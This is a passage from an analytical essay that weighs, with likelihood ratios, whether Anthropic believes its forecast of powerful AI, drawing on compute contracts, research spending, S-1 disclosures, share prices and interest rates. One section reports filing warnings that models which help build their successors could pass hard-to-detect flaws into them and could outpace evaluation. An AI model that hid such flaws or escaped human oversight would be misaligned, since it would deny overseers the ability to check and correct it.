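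likelihood ratio = P(contracts | believer) / P(contracts | doubter)

A reader's odds that Anthropic is a believer, after seeing the contracts, should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If 60 of the believers and 15 of the doubters would have signed, the ratio is 4. A reader who started undecided, at odds of one to one, should then have odds of four to one, or 80% confidence that Anthropic is a believer.

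The table does the same sum for each reading. The numbers are invented to show what each reading claims.

| Reading of the orders | Believers who would sign, out of 100 | Doubters who would sign, out of 100 | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that Anthropic is a believer, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly sign of confidence | 60 | 15 | 4 | 80% |
| Too small for the forecast | 15 | 60 | 0.25 | 20% |
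| Doubt about revenue timing only | 40 | 40 | 1 | 50% |
| Present demand | 60 | 60 | 1 | 50% |

The $900.9 billion order can be evidence for or against the view that Anthropic believes its forecast, depending on how much a company that believed the forecast would have ordered. If such companies would mostly have ordered three times as much, an order of this size is a sign that Anthropic doubts its forecast.

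Doubt about revenue and present demand both give a ratio of 1, so the size of the orders can't show which one explains them, but a change in what customers promise might. If large customers offered to pay now for compute in 2029, a company that believed its forecast but had held back for fear of late revenue would order more than they paid for, because the prepayments would make a shortfall easier to survive. A company that just follows demand would order only what they paid for.

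The ratio doesn't depend on how likely the event was. Suppose that one in 100 believers and one in 10,000 doubters would have placed the trillion-dollar order that Amodei rejected. Almost nobody would have placed it, but the ratio would be 100, and seeing the order placed would make the undecided reader about 99% sure that Anthropic believes its forecast.

The real ratio is easier to estimate from what doubters do, and from choices that a believer and a doubter would make differently if they had the same customers.

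### Companies that expect less and spend as much

OpenAI is the obvious comparison. According to capefearadvisors, OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs. OpenAI paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Those payments come to as much as about $1.30 per dollar of revenue, though some may not have been for compute, and OpenAI has other suppliers.

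Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in the same year, or $1.60 for each dollar of sales. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* puts Anthropic's operating loss at $8.06 billion, or about $1.76 per dollar of sales, against $1.60 for OpenAI. Anthropic had talked about discipline and was widely thought to be criticising OpenAI, yet it lost slightly more relative to its size. The two companies' plans for the rest of the decade are also similar. OpenAI's reduced target is $600 billion through 2030, and Anthropic has already signed for $451.6 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030.

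OpenAI is a poor example of a doubter, though, because its leaders also expect very capable AI soon. The large cloud companies are a better test. Amodei said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that he was "one of the most bullish" people about how fast AI would improve. If he is right, most other buyers of compute expect slower progress than he does. Those buyers also order most of the compute, since Anthropic's planned growth in 2027 is only about a tenth of the industry's.

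In February 2025, when Microsoft was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Patel that he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI and would look instead for the world economy to grow at 10% a year. A company can evidently spend heavily on data centres without its chief executive putting a date on powerful AI.

But a cloud company can absorb a mistake more easily than Anthropic can. Microsoft can cover the loss with profits from Windows and Office, or rent the surplus capacity to someone else, while Anthropic has only Claude. A company that doubted the forecast and had no other business would be much more nervous about owing 11 times its annual sales. Some of the cloud companies' spending also counts Anthropic's order a second time, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft build partly to supply Anthropic and OpenAI. They can build without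 their own view on when powerful AI will arrive if a customer that has one has promised to pay.

The comparison therefore raises the estimate of how many doubters would sign. About 15 in 100 is far too low for well-funded companies, and it looks low even for an AI laboratory.

### Two thirds of the compute goes to research

Anthropic chooses how to divide its compute between research and customers, so the split may be better evidence of its beliefs than its compute orders are. It doesn't publish the split, but Tom's Hardware estimated limits on it from the S-1.

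| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 52% | 66% |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Total spending on compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Sales grew 14-fold between the two periods, but the share of compute that served paying customers fell. A company that was only chasing demand should have raised that share. Moving a tenth of all its compute from research to customers in the first half of 2026 would have cut Anthropic's research by about $900 million and brought in about $6 billion of sales, or $5 billion after partner fees and marketing. This assumes that enough customers were waiting and would have paid the usual prices. Even if only half that demand existed, Anthropic gave up a lot of money to keep its researchers supplied with compute.

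A company that believed its forecast would use compute for research, but so might one that doubted the forecast and expected its next model to sell better than the current one. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in the draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. A laboratory that shifted its research compute to serving customers would do very well for half a year, then probably lose many of those customers.

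Anthropic's research spending also pays back fast enough to make sense to someone who gives the forecast no weight. Training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion over the half-year, and quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter. If better models caused half of that rise and the customers stayed, the extra sales, after serving costs and fees, would cover all of that spending in about three quarters.

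How Anthropic divides its research compute is harder to reconcile with the forecast. In a sample week in July, it used 6% of its AI research compute for safety, or 12% counting only AI-driven research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believed that, and thought powerful AI was one to three years away, might be expected to devote more than 6% to safety. Safety research may need people more than chips, and one week is a small sample. Still, the 6% share looks more like the choice of a company in a race than of one that expects to face this danger by 2029.

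On balance, the share of compute that Anthropic keeps for research is slight evidence that it believes its forecast. If 60% of companies that believed such a forecast would keep two thirds of their compute for research during a shortage, and 40% of companies that doubted it would do the same, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favour of belief.

### Contracts that outlast the forecast

Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs to April 2036, and some of Anthropic's payments continue to 2045. A critic might ask why a company that expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" by 2029 is arranging electricity for the 2040s.

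Anthropic would have reason to sign long compute contracts whether or not it believed its forecast. If it expected millions of AI geniuses, it would want to reserve compute for them early, but long contracts are also cheaper than renting month by month. Suppliers also influence how long contracts last. A developer who borrows to build a data centre needs a tenant for long enough to repay the lender, which is probably why building leases last 15 or 20 years and chip leases last five.

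If Anthropic believes its forecast, it also has a reason to avoid long contracts. If AI soon helps engineers design much better chips, a company that leases 2027 chips for five years will still be paying for them in 2031, when competitors have faster ones. Anthropic's five-year leases would then be a poor choice, unless compute was so scarce that even old chips were worth the rent. Because belief in the forecast gives reasons both for and against long contracts, their length is about equally likely whether or not Anthropic believes it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.

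The SpaceX contract's cancellation terms reveal more than its length. From early 2027, just when Anthropic predicted on a 2025 web page that powerful AI would emerge, SpaceX can take its chips back on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic trusted that prediction, it probably wouldn't let a competitor reclaim 0.3 gigawatts or more of its chips in the first half of 2027 if it could avoid it. Anthropic was desperate for chips in May and may have had to accept Musk's terms, but it later enlarged the deal and still let either side cancel. This suggests that Anthropic doubted the early date, but it is hardly any evidence that Anthropic doubted the one to three years Amodei gave in February, since powerful AI could arrive long after the contract's early months.

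### Orders that grew after revenue

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew almost sixfold in the first nine months of 2026, while its revenue run rate grew almost eightfold. The commitments equaled about six years of sales at the start of the period and a little over four years at the end.

Those commitments leave out equipment leases such as Broadcom's. With leases and later contracts included, the total is about 11 times the run rate. No equivalent total has been published for the end of 2025. If the whole $50 billion Fluidstack project consisted of leases, it and the $55 billion of minimum commitments would total about $105 billion, or almost 12 times that year-end's run rate. That estimate is a guess, but on either measure orders grew roughly in proportion to sales.

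The internal projection that Futurum reported fits the same pattern. If Anthropic pays its signed contracts evenly between October 2027 and the end of 2030, it will have paid about $334 billion by the end of 2029, more than four times the projected $80 billion. The two figures don't cover exactly the same costs, but Anthropic's run rate was also about four times its base case for 2026. Its revenue expectations and its compute bill seem to have grown by about the same factor, while its forecast for powerful AI stayed the same or moved later.

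Anthropic's forecast hasn't changed, so it can't explain a fourfold increase in orders. But whether or not Anthropic believed the forecast, it would have had to wait for revenue before lenders and suppliers let it buy this much, so the timing of the orders is weak evidence either way.

Present demand doesn't explain all of the spending either. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers had delivered the capacity. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized sales in the second quarter and about a quarter more than its run rate in October. Anthropic also warned in the filing that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives ahead of the revenue it will support. So Anthropic is buying capacity for customers it doesn't have yet, but someone who doubted its forecast and expected sales to grow by a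 third a year would do the same.

If the size and timing of the orders together have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the research share has one of 1.5, their product is 1.8, which should move an undecided reader from 50% to about 64%. These ratios are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the research share adds evidence the orders don't already provide. But the guesses would have to be very different for Anthropic's spending to justify near certainty in either direction.

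The result applies to Amodei's February hunch, but the ratio is probably below 1 for the web page's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027, because Anthropic will have too little compute in that period to train the five-gigawatt model it described to the government.

### What Anthropic wrote for investors

A chief executive who exaggerates in an interview runs little risk, since an investor who sues generally has to prove that he meant to mislead or was reckless. But a company is liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement even if it made an honest mistake. This rule also applies to opinions. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in a registration statement can be untrue if the company doesn't hold it.

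So it matters whether Anthropic repeated its forecast in the S-1. None of the passages that news outlets and commentators have quoted gives a date for powerful AI. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) quotes the closest one, in which Anthropic says it believes AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater effect than industrialisation, electricity or the internet. After *Omnicare*, that sentence would be legally risky if nobody at Anthropic believed it. But "rapidly" could mean three years or fifteen, so the sentence doesn't repeat the forecast.

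Anthropic gave a date of "late 2026 or early 2027" in 2025 but wrote "rapidly" in 2026. The change might reflect lost confidence or legal caution. US law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits if the company adds suitable warnings, but the protection excludes initial public offerings. If Anthropic had written that powerful AI would arrive by 2028 and it had not, shareholders could have sued over the forecast, however sincere it was. Anthropic therefore had reason to leave the date out whether or not it believed its forecast, so the omission is almost no evidence of what it believed.

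Anthropic disclosed more about AI that builds AI. It told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", according to Nolan. thezvi considers recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. Amodei's forecast depends partly on the same process, so Anthropic has described the mechanism behind the forecast in a legal document, though it left out the date.

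Anthropic also warned that models which help build their successors could copy hard-to-detect flaws into them, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

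Anthropic made its strongest statement on 2 November, a week after the public filing, when it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Rijo notes that Anthropic based this on internal estimates and on expectations for future models. The company has not found that any current model crosses the threshold, and it is still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had not always noticed such accelerations promptly.

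A company could double the speed of its AI research and still be years from powerful AI, which would outperform Nobel laureates in biology. But Anthropic told the securities regulator that progress might be about to speed up dramatically, while someone who doubted the forecast would expect progress to be flattening.

The sentence sits among the risk factors, where lawyers have an incentive to include everything because failing to warn of something that happens can cost a company far more than warning of something that doesn't. The warning also makes the shares sound exciting. But the threshold belongs to Anthropic's safety policy, so meeting it would bring new obligations, and "imminently" is a strong word for a lawyer to approve. If a company that believed its forecast was twice as likely to write the sentence as one that doubted it, a reader who began undecided and had reached 64% confidence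 that Anthropic believes its forecast should move to about 78%. That is about as large a shift as the chip contracts and research budget produced together.

### What the share price adds

Investors in the listing were judging Anthropic's prospects, so their decisions are evidence of whether the forecast is right, and only indirect evidence of whether Anthropic believes it. The $83 offering price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on its outstanding shares, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar claims, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Bankers and journalists had been discussing a valuation of $2 trillion in early October.

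Anthropic's valuation is weak evidence that investors expect powerful AI on Amodei's schedule, as an invented example shows. Suppose that if powerful AI arrives on that schedule, Anthropic has $1 trillion of sales in 2030 and keeps a quarter as profit. At 25 times profit it would then be worth $6.25 trillion, which is about $3.6 trillion today if investors want a 15% annual return. Suppose that if powerful AI doesn't arrive on schedule, Anthropic is worth $1 trillion today as a very good software company. A price of $1.5 trillion then implies about a 19% chance of powerful AI on schedule. But if Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion as a software company, the same price implies no chance.

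Even with the right assumptions, noise in the share price would make the chance hard to infer. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic a Millionaire-Maker Stock at These Valuations?* (2026) reports that the shares fell to $73.85 in the week after the listing and were back above $110 by early December. In the example, the implied chance would have gone from 13% to 38% in about a week. Amodei's essay announcing the six-week training delay came out in that time, but the delay should, if anything, have lowered the chance.

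*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investment page, found no single proven cause for the fall. Observers mentioned a general drop in technology shares, doubts about whether AI spending would pay off, the high valuation, and the prospect of more shares coming onto the market. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares closed 17% above the offering price on the first day, while US indexes hit seven-month lows. Analysts who read the same prospectus have published values from $92 to $300 a share.

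finanzen.at argues that the private sale to Anthropic's suppliers signals conviction, because they can see its demand for compute. They can. But they can also expect to get much of the money back as orders, so a doubter in their position might have bought too.

Share sales by insiders are more informative, because insiders know what Anthropic's managers know. Existing holders sold about 24 million of the first 980 million shares, worth $2 billion, by Hindustan Times' figures. Most of them had agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders for up to a year. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, and more shares may become free to trade from 15 December. An employee who expects powerful AI within three years, with Anthropic in the lead, has a good reason to keep their shares. How much staff sell as these limits end will be better evidence of belief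 inside the company than the price the public paid, although many who believe the forecast will still sell some shares to pay for things such as a house.

Anthropic itself sold roughly a tenth of its outstanding shares in the offering and the private sale. Including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy, it received about $118 billion, which takes its cash to around $250 billion. If its managers had been certain that the shares would triple by 2029, they would have given up about $235 billion of future value by selling. A confident owner would rather borrow, and Anthropic had just $6.2 billion of debt at the end of September. Managers who doubted the forecast would have sold at that price, but so would managers who believed it, feared that revenue might come a year late and couldn't borrow $100 billion on reasonable terms.

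### Interest rates and transformative AI

A company's share price reflects investors' views about that company as well as about AI. In a 2023 essay and a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) as a cleaner measure. They argue that these rates would already be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon.

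The argument begins with how people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, and may want to borrow against the future. If most people feel that way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to persuade anyone to lend. Economists often write this as

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and γ is how strongly they prefer to spread spending evenly over time. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If people expected 10% growth, it would be 11%. Even a one-in-ten chance of 30% growth next year would raise the one-year rate to about 5.5%.

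Expecting disaster should also raise interest rates. People who think they may not be alive in ten years have less reason to save, and the annual probability of extinction adds directly to ρ. Amodei's 10% to 25%, spread evenly over the next ten years, would add about 1 to 3 points to the rate. So investors should demand more interest whether they expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found in data from many countries that higher expected growth does go with higher long-term real rates. In 2023 they concluded that rates were far too low for markets to be expecting either outcome within 30 years.

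One reply is that the market may be wrong. A trader who is sure that transformative AI is coming can bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds short, but the bet pays only once other investors come to agree, and it may lose money every month until then. Traders who hold this view would need a great deal of capital to move the government bond market by themselves. Defenders of the argument can answer that a trader who is right about a change this large could make an enormous profit well before the technology arrives, so someone should already be making the bet.

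Another reply is that the formula treats everyone as one typical saver whose consumption grows with the economy. If people instead expect AI to enrich the owners of computers and take their own jobs, they may save more as a precaution or rush to buy assets before their wages disappear, which could hold rates down even if most of them believed Amodei.

thezvi makes a related point about Anthropic's own securities, which is that its shares and its bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Comparing their prices therefore can't reveal the risk of extinction. The argument about interest rates avoids this difficulty, because it depends on how much people want to spend beforehand, and nobody has to collect anything afterwards.

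In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If the formula above is right, investors responded to better models by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. Alternatively, the formula may leave out something important.

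Rising rates would be just as hard to interpret. In late November 2026, investors expected the US central bank to raise rates in December, but *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* links this to three months of stubborn inflation. The AI industry's borrowing could also raise real rates, because data centres compete with houses and factories for savings. This could happen whether the companies were building for powerful AI or for a very popular programming tool.

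The bond market can show at most what investors expect, and Amodei has never claimed that investors agree with him. If rates stay low and he is sincere, he thinks the market is mistaken, as founders often do. His company can act on that view by locking in today's rates for as long as possible. Anthropic has fixed the price of some of its chips for five years and the interest on notes it may issue to Broadcom at 9%. But a company with a large electricity bill would have wanted fixed prices even if it doubted the forecast.
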